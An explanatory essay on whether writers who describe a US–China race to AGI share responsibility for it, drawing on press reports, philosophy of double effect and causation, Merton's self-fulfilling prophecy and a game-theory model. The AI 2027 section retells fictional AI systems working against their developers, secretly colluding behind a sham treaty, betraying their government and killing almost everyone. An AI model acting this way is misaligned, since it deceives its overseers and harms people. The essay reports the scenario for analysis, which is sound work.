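# Describing an AI Race and Promoting One: The Responsibility of Writers on US–China Competition

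## What the question is and who is being asked

Since about 2017, American reporters, officials, executives and essayists have said that the United States and China are racing to build artificial intelligence. Some only describe the race, while others add that America has to win it. According to some critics, even people who only describe a race help to bring it about and so are partly responsible for what follows, but this is disputed. The dispute is about the responsibility of people who write and speak in public, not that of engineers when they build AI systems or officials when they make policy.

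The two kinds of statement look like this:

> "Both countries are investing heavily to reach AGI first."
>
> "We must reach AGI before China does."

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Superintelligence is AI far beyond them.) The first sentence is a factual claim and the second is advice to a "we", so most readers would say that only the second writer has taken a side. The first sentence is less straightforward than it looks, though, because "to reach AGI first" is a claim about what the investors want. Anyone with the accounts can add up the investment, but a writer who gets the total right can still be wrong about the motive.

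The vocabulary got harder to follow in the autumn of 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that President Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general. An American official who talks about SI may therefore mean ordinary AI, such as a chatbot.

### Three things called a race

In August 2025, Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* described OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta as together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres that they believed would lead to AGI. These companies are racing each other, and presumably still would be if China had no AI industry.

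States also compete for economic and military advantage through AI, and this contest has no obvious end. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, as saying that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". That is a contest over exports, technical standards and market share, in which a country can lead one year and trail the next. It also does not depend on AGI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction".

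There is also a race between states to build AGI. People who believe in this race think it does have a finish line, because they expect the first country to build AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. According to Time, such a country might find a way to disable an enemy's nuclear arsenal.

Because "race" can mean any of these, people easily mistake evidence of one race for evidence of another. On the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as some of OpenAI's best, at a much lower cost by DeepSeek's own figures. The release is good evidence of competition between companies but weak evidence of whether the Chinese government wants AGI, which specialists on China dispute. Two months later, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote to the White House that "our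 lead is not wide and is narrowing". "Our" could mean OpenAI's or America's, and this ambiguity made the letter more effective.

### A scale of statements

Between reporting a race and urging one there are several intermediate things that a writer can do.

| Kind of statement | Invented example | What the writer vouches for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attributed report | "The senator said on Tuesday that China is trying to build AGI before the United States." | That the senator said it |
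| Claim in the writer's own voice | "China is trying to build AGI before the United States." | That it is so |
| Forecast | "By 2029 each government will be running a national project to build AGI first." | That it will probably be so |
| Race framing | "On the last lap, America's lead over China is down to four months." | That a contest is the right picture |
| Warning | "If neither government slows down, one of them will switch on a system it has not tested." | That harm may follow |
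| Advocacy | "The United States must build AGI before China does, and Congress should pay for it." | That somebody ought to act |

The own-voice claim and the forecast are both race claims, meaning statements of fact or prediction that two or more parties are competing to reach an AI goal first. The order of the rows is rough. Race framing, the choice to present AI development as a contest with a winner and a loser when it could be presented differently, can appear in any of the other rows. Some warnings are about racing and give a reason to slow down, while others are about losing ("China is four months behind") and give a reason to speed up, which makes them very close to advocacy.

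Published sentences often fit more than one row. Before the September 2026 summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, a Straits Times reporter wrote in *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) that "the race for AI supremacy" would hang over the meeting. The reporter attributes the phrase to no one, so the claim is the reporter's own, though it is a vague claim about supremacy that doesn't mention AGI. Berkowitz reported Trump's opinion that what matters most "in the AI race is beating China". The wish to beat China is Trump's, but the sentence leaves unclear whether Berkowitz also believes there is a race, and a hurried reader will assume that both men do.

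### Who is writing

Newspaper readers take a reporter's facts on trust and don't expect advice, so a reporter's first duty is presumably to get the facts right and attribute opinions clearly. Forecasters may describe a future in detail without thinking it certain, as in *AI 2027*, a scenario about a US–China race to AGI, and they have some duty to stop readers from mistaking a scenario for news. Essayists are free to argue, and readers know that they are arguing.

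Authors at think tanks and on government commissions have fewer readers, but those readers can act on what they read. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, recommended in 2021 a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. When a commission overstates a rival's progress, the mistake can quickly affect government spending.

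Executives often have something to sell. Alexandr Wang, while he ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and his company won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Transformer also retells a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A statement can be true even if the speaker has an interest in it, but the interest gives him a reason to check it less carefully than he should, and gives the audience a reason to want to know about the interest. Journalists can have interests too. The Transformer article discloses that the site's main funder also paid for two of the think tanks in the story.

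People also move between the roles in the table. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2017 that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay in The Cairo Review, describes him as a staunch proponent of winning that race by 2025. Its author, a critic of American export controls, treats the change as a reversal. But Amodei might have decided that the race he feared had started anyway.

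### Cause, blame and complicity

"Responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about writers tend to switch between them. Suppose a radio presenter announces that a bridge is closed, drivers detour through a village, and one of them hits a cyclist. The announcement was one cause of the accident, since without it that driver would have been somewhere else. This makes the presenter causally responsible, which is not in itself a criticism.

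Blame also requires a fault. The presenter would be at fault if, for example, he had no good evidence that the bridge was closed, or if he knew that the village road was dangerous and could easily have named a safer one. Complicity is narrower still, because it requires knowingly helping someone else commit a wrong. The presenter would be complicit if he told a friend with an overloaded lorry which roads the police were not watching.

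Similarly, a reporter might be a small part of the cause of an AI race and deserve no blame for it. Even the reporter's causal role is hard to establish, because thousands of people write about the race. Removing any one article would probably change nothing, though removing all of them might change a good deal. Complicity also requires a wrong to take part in. Someone who believes that the United States ought to race will regard a writer who encourages it as helpful rather than complicit.

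### The American race story, 2017 to 2026

Transformer's article traces the story through nine years and is critical of it. One of the researchers behind the article calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". The dates and quotations are easy to check. The article's thesis, that companies sold the story to politicians, is harder to show because the politicians might have come to believe it anyway.

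In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Soon after, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the AI contest between the US and China to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the US Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

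AGI was still marginal to most of this. The Cairo Review dates the change to 2021 and 2022, when people who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI began to worry about China in particular, and that it would get to AGI first. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips to China. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and in the following years the idea spread from AI research circles to officials that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep the advantage. Two widely read essays from 2024 carried these ideas further: Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" and "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI.

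The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". That July the administration published America's AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance and, as Time noted, never mentions AGI. So within about three years officials had gone from talking about general rivalry to talking about a race for AGI, and then mostly back to general rivalry, using the word "race" throughout.

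The two governments have also held talks on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed to try again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

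In late September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that touch on national security. China's commerce ministry described this as the countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had held earlier talks in Geneva. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted these contacts with Trump's public statements. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and before meeting Xi he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". In the same week, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg wrote that Altman's statement undercut the industry's usual argument that it is in a race it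 can't escape.

The Washington summit ended with an agreement on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, but CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that there had been no major breakthrough. The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

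Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips again on November 16. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week, and in an interview on November 20 Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. He said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported the agreement and described the two countries as competing for AI supremacy. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

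A reporter could write up those ten days as a race or as a negotiation without getting a single fact wrong.

### Three positions and four disputes

On the messenger view, a writer who accurately describes a race bears no blame for it. On the co-author view, describing a race can help cause it, so the writer shares responsibility. Several critics of race language come close to the second view. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge anthology from the Bennett School of Public Policy, warns that the arms-race framing can become self-fulfilling, meaning that it comes true because people believe it and act on it. The Cairo Review applies the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" to the race for AGI as it stood in 2025. On the third view, open advocacy is justified because America ought to win, and people who think so should say so, as Wang did in his advertisement.

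People who hold these views disagree about whether a text can describe a race without also recommending one, and about how far accuracy excuses a writer whose words do harm. They also disagree about the empirical question of how race language affects readers and governments, and about whether anyone, including critics of the race, can write about it without contributing to it.

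## The case that accurate reporters of a race are blameless

Defenders of the messenger view claim only that accurate reporters are blameless, so they can admit that reports of a race do some harm, as the radio presenter's announcement did. They have at least six arguments, two of which are hard to reconcile.

Almost nobody blames a wire reporter for quoting a senator, so the arguments need a harder case.

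### A scenario as the test case

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) narrates a race to superintelligence month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material to make it readable. In the story, the fictional American company OpenBrain leads and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, follows some months behind. In mid-2026 China's leader commits fully to the race and begins to nationalise AI research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, the US president orders cyberattacks in return, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August the White House has asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, and American diplomats are ignoring Chinese approaches about arms control.

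The story splits into two endings in October 2027. OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that their newest system is working against them, a whistleblower has told The New York Times, and a committee of company managers and officials must decide whether to keep using the system. DeepCent is two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop when they are winning. The American and Chinese AIs later make a deal with each other behind a sham peace treaty, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against, and OpenBrain shuts the system down and builds one whose reasoning people can read.

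The race with China continues in the second ending too. The president forces OpenBrain's main American rivals to sell it most of their computing power, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20 to 50 per cent. His options include a compromise with China, but he picks a strategy called "We win, they lose". A treaty follows, but the Chinese AI secretly betrays China while negotiating it. Around 2030 the Chinese government falls, and countries join a world government under "obvious US control". Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, credits "AI safety regulations" with this ending's happy outcome, but in the story one company slows down for a few months and America goes on to win.

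The *AI 2027* website says the scenario recommends neither ending. It calls the scenario "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives predictive accuracy as the goal, though its writers add that they think slowing down is a better choice than racing. They also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards good futures, which goes beyond forecasting. The scenario also moves faster than they expected events to. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but that AGI would more likely than not come later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Eli Lifland, another co-author, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague stories are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific one is useful even if it is unlikely.

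According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it. One was Vice President JD Vance, as Axios' *First look* (2026) also noted. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, Vance mentioned having read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

That answer is roughly what critics of the scenario fear. Lindsay, who studies security at Georgia Tech, complains that stories about AGI securitise it, meaning they persuade people that it is an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. Defence contractors and procurement offices then profit from the prospect of a Chinese victory. Lindsay quotes the passage in which White House officials believe they must keep going or "catastrophically lose to China". In the race ending, this belief helps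 to get everyone killed, but people can repeat the belief without mentioning the ending. Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero, so readers who expect it sooner will find the complaint weaker.

### The public's need to know

Competition between nuclear powers over a dangerous technology can hurt people who have no say in it. Citizens can object to their government's part in the competition only if they know what the government is doing and why, and they depend mostly on reporters to tell them.

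According to the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, President Trump was due to sign an order in May 2026 creating voluntary government reviews of advanced AI models before release. He postponed it, telling reporters that America was leading China and that "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". He signed a weaker version on June 2. An American who wondered what had happened to the first version needed to know that the president believed in a race, and his belief would have been news even if there were no race.

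An objector can accept this argument but reply that it covers little. It justifies reporting that Trump believes there is a race. It does not yet justify a reporter's saying in her own voice that there is one, and the public does not need false claims. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, China had committed to that race by mid-2026.

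Defenders reply that they meant to protect only accurate writers, and that people need to hear about some dangers before anyone can be sure of them. A forecaster who labels a guess as a guess has told readers something true about the evidence. This reply is fair, but it narrows the original defence, which now protects a claim about a race only as far as the evidence supports it.

### Intending and foreseeing

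A reporter who writes that two countries are racing usually doesn't want them to race. Philosophers discuss why this might matter under the name of double effect, an idea they usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a man may kill an attacker if he means only to save his own life. In its modern form the principle permits an act that has both a good and a bad effect, on four conditions:

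- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The agent aims at the good effect and not at the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify accepting the bad one.

The standard illustration compares two bomber pilots. One bombs an arms factory, knowing the explosion will kill people who live nearby. The other bombs the same number of people in their homes to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The second pilot intends the deaths and the first only foresees them, because if all the residents had been away that night, the first raid would still have succeeded and the second would have failed.

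The same test works on writers. If nobody in Washington or Beijing races any harder after reading them, a news reporter has lost nothing, but Alexandr Wang has wasted the money he spent on his Washington Post advertisement. An executive who describes China's progress accurately to win a defence contract has also failed, because he needed officials to be frightened into spending. He therefore intends at least part of the harm, even though he looks like a reporter.

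Kokotajlo and colleagues pass this test, though less comfortably than the news reporter. A warning works by alarming people, so they did mean to cause some fear. They wanted readers to fear racing, which is easy to confuse with the fear of losing. Still, they would have had no reason to be disappointed if every reader had responded by wanting to slow down.

A reporter who passes the test must still meet the fourth condition, so any harm she foresees has to be worth accepting. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer added that soldiers must try to reduce the harm they foresee, even at some risk to themselves. By the same reasoning, a reporter who knows that a sentence will mislead officials, and could fix it in five minutes but doesn't, deserves blame for carelessness even if she meant no harm.

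Some philosophers doubt that intention matters in this way. T. M. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that a person's intentions usually reveal something about the person but do not decide whether the act was permissible. If a hawk and a pacifist published the same article word for word, it would presumably have the same effect on the Pentagon. But the messenger view is about blame, which depends a good deal on what we should think of the person, so a reporter could agree with Scanlon and keep most of this defence.

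### Readers who decide for themselves

Suppose a senator reads an accurate article about Chinese data centres and votes for a crash programme to build AGI. The senator could have voted against it. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal link between the first person's act and the harm that follows. If that is right, the programme is the senator's doing and not the reporter's.

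The reactions to *AI 2027* support this to some extent, because readers drew different lessons from the same text, and the text alone can't explain the difference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. In its *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a MIRI commentator called the race ending the only realistic one and told lots of people to read the scenario. Vance, another reader, worried about what China would do during a pause.

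However, readers may be less free than this argument assumes. In Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, the writer describes publishing a book of hypothetical disasters and telling readers not to base decisions on it. They were frightened anyway, and some asked for advice. The writer thinks viral AI scenarios affect officials in much the same way, even with disclaimers.

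The complaint only partly fits *AI 2027*. Gizmodo's writer says speculative authors start from an apocalypse and work backwards, but Kokotajlo and colleagues say they started from the present, kept asking what would happen next, and had no particular ending in mind. They also meant the scenario as a prediction, so readers who take it as one haven't misread it. But frightened people do deliberate badly, and a disclaimer doesn't calm them.

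Hart and Honoré's own conditions also limit the argument. A senator who acts on an exaggerated report has not made an informed choice, so the defence does not cover inaccurate writers. Hart and Honoré also accepted that someone who gives another person a reason to act can share responsibility for the act. Blaming the writer does not excuse the senator, just as convicting a getaway driver does not excuse the bank robber. Defenders will answer that the driver knew about the robbery and wanted it to succeed, while the reporter did not want a crash programme. That seems right, but it excuses the reporter because of the reporter's intentions, rather than because the senator chose freely.

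### A rivalry with its own causes

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state feel less safe, and that state responds in kind. This can happen without newspapers, because the states can watch each other.

Ferguson calls China's fear of American AI rational, and Chinese officials would presumably have felt it even if no journalist had ever written the word "race". He lists many things that China could have noticed for itself by June 2026. American export controls deny it the most advanced chips. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced a strategy in January to build an "AI-first" fighting force. Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave access only to selected organisations. Ferguson estimates that the United States would have such models for at least six months while China had none.

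But a security dilemma depends on what each side believes about the other, and some of those beliefs come from the press. Press coverage may matter more for AI than it did for missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they can count missiles or planes, and that the available tests are imprecise. Governments that can't measure a rival's strength probably rely more on what people say about it.

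Ferguson himself gives an awkward example, citing headlines in The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times about AI's part in the US–Israeli war with Iran. He writes that such reports "almost certainly exaggerate the importance of AI" in the campaign, but almost certainly frighten America's adversaries anyway. He has no direct evidence of what the adversaries felt, but if he is right, journalists added somewhat to a rivalry that had many other causes.

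A defender can say that the messenger view was never meant to excuse exaggeration, and that one accurate article adds almost nothing to what an intelligence service already knows. The second point is persuasive for a single article but much less so for the press as a whole, and it doesn't help a writer whose readers include the vice president. At most, it shows that a writer's contribution to the race is small.

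### If careful writers fell silent

If reporters stopped describing a race, the people who want one, or who profit from talk of one, would keep promoting it. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. They also quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Ferguson describes a political action committee, Leading the Future, that argues that AI rules would help China overtake America. It raised more than $125 million in a year, some of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In May 2026 Anthropic urged American policymakers to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. People who heard only from these sources would hear about the race constantly but seldom learn that anyone doubted it.

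However, "Someone worse would do it if I didn't" is a suspicious excuse. In a well-known example from 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who hates chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. George learns that a keener man will take the job if he refuses. Many people think it would be acceptable for George to refuse, even though the weapons would then be developed sooner. But by taking the job, George would be doing something he thinks is wrong. Accurate reporting isn't wrong to begin with, so the reporter has less to excuse.

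A better objection is that reporters have an alternative to silence. They can cover the budgets, the chips and the negotiations without presenting them as a race to a finish line. Defenders should accept this, since they can treat it as a reason to report well. But their argument then applies only to writers who check and correct the partisans' story rather than repeat it.

### Warnings that prevent what they describe

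A self-negating prophecy is a prediction that fails because people believed it and acted to prevent it. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, and workers organised to bargain for better terms, which slowed the decline Marx had predicted. Someone whose forecast of a disastrous AI race frightens both governments into avoiding it deserves thanks.

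A warning works only if readers believe it, can act on it, and act in a way that reduces the danger. Warnings about races tend to fail at the last step. Building a wall after a flood warning doesn't make the flood more likely, but a government that believes a warning about a race may speed up and make the race worse. The writer therefore has to give even a selfish and frightened government a reason not to race.

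*AI 2027* warns against racing because the winner may die along with the loser. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives a different reason. They argued that if one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project by hacking or, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. On their account, a Manhattan Project for AGI would be self-defeating because China would detect it and sabotage it.

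Wang had bought his advertisement only weeks earlier, and Schmidt had chaired the commission that called for much more military spending on AI. They may have changed their minds, but more likely they distinguished staying ahead of China from grabbing for superintelligence, since the paper also recommends strengthening American competitiveness, for example by making more chips at home. It is doubtful that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear that cyberattacks would stop a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, although they don't rule it out.

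Deterrence also works only on governments that believe in it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang said their theory already described the great powers' situation, but they needed those powers to read the description and act accordingly, so they can hardly say they were only describing it.

Ferguson describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies, which he compares to mafia families, and one between the superpowers. He wants the superpowers to reach détente by agreeing to control AI, as the Cold War powers eventually did with nuclear arms. He argues that China should want a deal now because it is behind, and that America should want one because its lead tempts China to seize control of Taiwan, where nearly all the most advanced chips are made, before the gap widens. Ferguson therefore considers a lead dangerous, whereas most people who write about the race think it makes a country safer.

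All these writers nevertheless provide material that readers who want to race can use. The better ending of *AI 2027* is an American victory. A hawk can take the advice on competitiveness from *Superintelligence Strategy* and ignore the rest. Ferguson tells Americans that they are ahead and that China may soon move against Taiwan, and some will conclude that they should arm faster. There is little evidence that the warnings have worked. Washington and Beijing did agree on a regular AI dialogue three months after Ferguson's paper appeared, but nothing shows that he or any of the others influenced that decision.

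This argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about the security dilemma. A warning can prevent a race only if writers influence governments, but the claim that rivalry would exist even if nobody reported it is a good defence only if writers have very little influence. A writer therefore can't consistently use both arguments.

The most defensible version of this case depends on what the writer could reasonably expect at the time. If a forecaster had good grounds for thinking that a warning would do more good than harm, she isn't at fault if it turns out to do more harm. But she has to keep checking whether those grounds still hold. Vance's answer to Douthat was some evidence that a reader could read the whole scenario and still worry mainly about China.

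In 2025 the AI Futures Project promised to follow its forecast with recommendations, and in July 2026 it published them as *AI 2040: Plan A*. The plan calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

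## The case that describing rivalry helps to create it

People who think writers help create the AI race by describing it need not think that those writers lie about the race or want one. They do have to explain how a description could change what the two governments do, and some of their explanations are much better than others.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, an early academic version of this case by two Cambridge researchers (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including careless work on safety and a higher chance of conflict. The narrative can do harm even if there is no race. If American officials wrongly believed that China was racing to build AGI, they might drop a safety rule, turn down an invitation to talks, or classify research that would have helped Chinese engineers make their own systems safer. An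 essay in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) argued more bluntly that the real danger for each country was that everyone would perceive a race and rush out unsafe AI, rather than that it would fall behind.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that US politicians routinely cite the race when they oppose regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation," not to burden developers with European-style rules. Cruz might well have opposed such rules anyway. But his argument works only on people who believe there is a race, and he didn't have to persuade them of that.

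Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh said that race talk reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing that it meant to lead the world in AI. They wanted researchers to find ways of describing the rush that would encourage collaboration instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become more sceptical. In a later book chapter, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he says the story that China is locked in a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar judgement, that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

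### Harding and the Cambridge anthology

Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project behind *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, headed global public policy at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from 2016 to 2020. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, she accepts that nations will inevitably compete over AI but objects to calling the competition an arms race.

Harding, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, argues that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race "will react accordingly". Because nobody knows where the finish line is, all they can do is avoid slowing down or helping anyone else speed up. If Harding is right that AI has no finish line, a government that thinks of it as a race never reaches a point at which it can safely relax.

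Discussing smaller powers in an interview with Khalili (2026) for WIRED, *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*, Harding said, "By believing it to be true, you make it true". Governments in London, Ottawa or Tokyo may conclude that AI is a contest between two superpowers and line up behind one of them. If enough of them do, there really are two blocs, and a government that wanted a coalition of middle powers has nobody left to join. The economist Diane Coyle has a related complaint, that the arms-race metaphor makes a country's interest in having its own AI look like choosing a side.

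The self-fulfilment argument is more convincing for countries joining a bloc than for the superpowers themselves. A country can join a bloc simply by deciding to, but the United States can't make China race just by believing that it is racing, because that also depends on what Beijing does.

Harding would like policymakers to compare AI to the space race instead, because she thinks it shows that diplomacy can turn a dangerous rivalry into a system of rules. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons from orbit, supports her view. Still, the comparison is an odd choice for someone who dislikes race language, because most people remember the space race for who got to the Moon first, and Booz Allen and CSIS made the same comparison in their sponsored Atlantic article.

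### Merton's bank

The best-known account of how a false belief can make itself true is Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Merton imagines the Last National Bank, which is sound in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour queue for their money, and others see the queue and join it. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so within two days the bank has failed and the rumour has become true.

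Merton reserved the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for beliefs that start out false. He called the result a "reign of error", because the prophet can point to what happened as proof that he was right from the start. Anyone who wrongly said in 2018 that China was racing for AGI could claim the same proof if China began to race in 2027.

Merton also gave the example of two nations that become convinced they will fight. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles help bring on the war they expected. Merton gave this example only a few lines and named no actual war, so it illustrates the idea without being evidence for it.

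In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) proposed a stricter test. A prophecy counts as self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and only if at least some of the people involved wrongly think that their belief just reflected the facts. He gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. The useful question is whether people would have gone home if the police had held back, since it may be pointless to ask whether the crowd was "really" violent beforehand. The same approach is helpful for China, whose leaders may not have a settled intention about AGI for anyone to discover.

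Biggs's test also exposes a weakness in the co-author view. Merton thought white Americans denied black Americans decent schools because they believed them less able, and that they then cited the poor results as proof. Biggs suspects the belief largely rationalised hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have improved the schools. Similarly, if American officials wanted to hold China back anyway, for military or commercial reasons, writers who told them about an AGI race may have influenced their speeches but not their policies.

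Scholars can also influence what they study. In *The Role of Self-Fulfilling and Self-Negating Prophecies in International Relations*, Houghton (2009) argued that two theories about peace are self-fulfilling rather than true or false for all time. One holds that democracies don't fight each other, and the other that countries that trade heavily don't. A leader who believes the theory about democracies will presumably see a fellow democracy's naval exercise as harmless, which helps keep the peace. Houghton thought that the "clash of civilizations", the theory that future conflicts will be between cultures, was self-negating when he wrote but could become self-fulfilling. A theory's effect therefore depends on how readers respond to it, and their response may change over time.

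### A game with a tipping point

An invented game shows how a belief about a rival can cause a race. Two states each choose to restrain themselves or to race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the deciding state in three versions of the game.

| What happens | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Ruinous race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
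| It races, the rival restrains | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| It restrains, the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, each state likes mutual restraint best, but it doesn't want to be the only one restraining itself. Its choice therefore depends on the chance, *p*, that it gives to the rival's racing:

- Restraint is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p*, which is 4 − 4*p*.
- Racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, which is 3 − *p*.

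Racing is better when 3 − *p* is greater than 4 − 4*p*, which is when *p* is above one third. If officials put *p* at 25 per cent, restraint is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so they restrain. Then they read an alarming report and raise their estimate to 40 per cent. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so they race, even though neither the technology nor what they want has changed.

If the officials had started at 5 per cent and ended at 20, the report would have moved them just as far, but they would have continued to show restraint. The same article can therefore be harmless one year and lead officials to race the next. A report can also stop officials from racing by lowering their estimate from 40 per cent to 25, so a writer with good evidence that China isn't racing does some good by publishing it.

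An alarming report about a rival fulfills itself only if the rival responds. Suppose the report is false, and Chinese officials know this but can see that Americans believe it. If they think this belief puts the chance that America will race above one in three, their own best choice is to race, which makes the report true.

*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes this problem in AI companies' warnings about China, which they aim at Washington even though China is "an audience too". Western talk of a winner-take-all contest pushes China to speed up, Werner argues, and China's progress then seems to justify the talk. Werner accepts that companies could reasonably try to alarm policymakers if China were fully committed to AI and Washington were lagging. In the game, *p* would then be close to 1, and a state that didn't know this would end up with 0 instead of 2.

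The loop is a problem for the messenger view because careful attribution doesn't break it. A newspaper can accurately report that the American president believes in a race, without saying that there is one, and still give Beijing what is, in this game, a reason to race.

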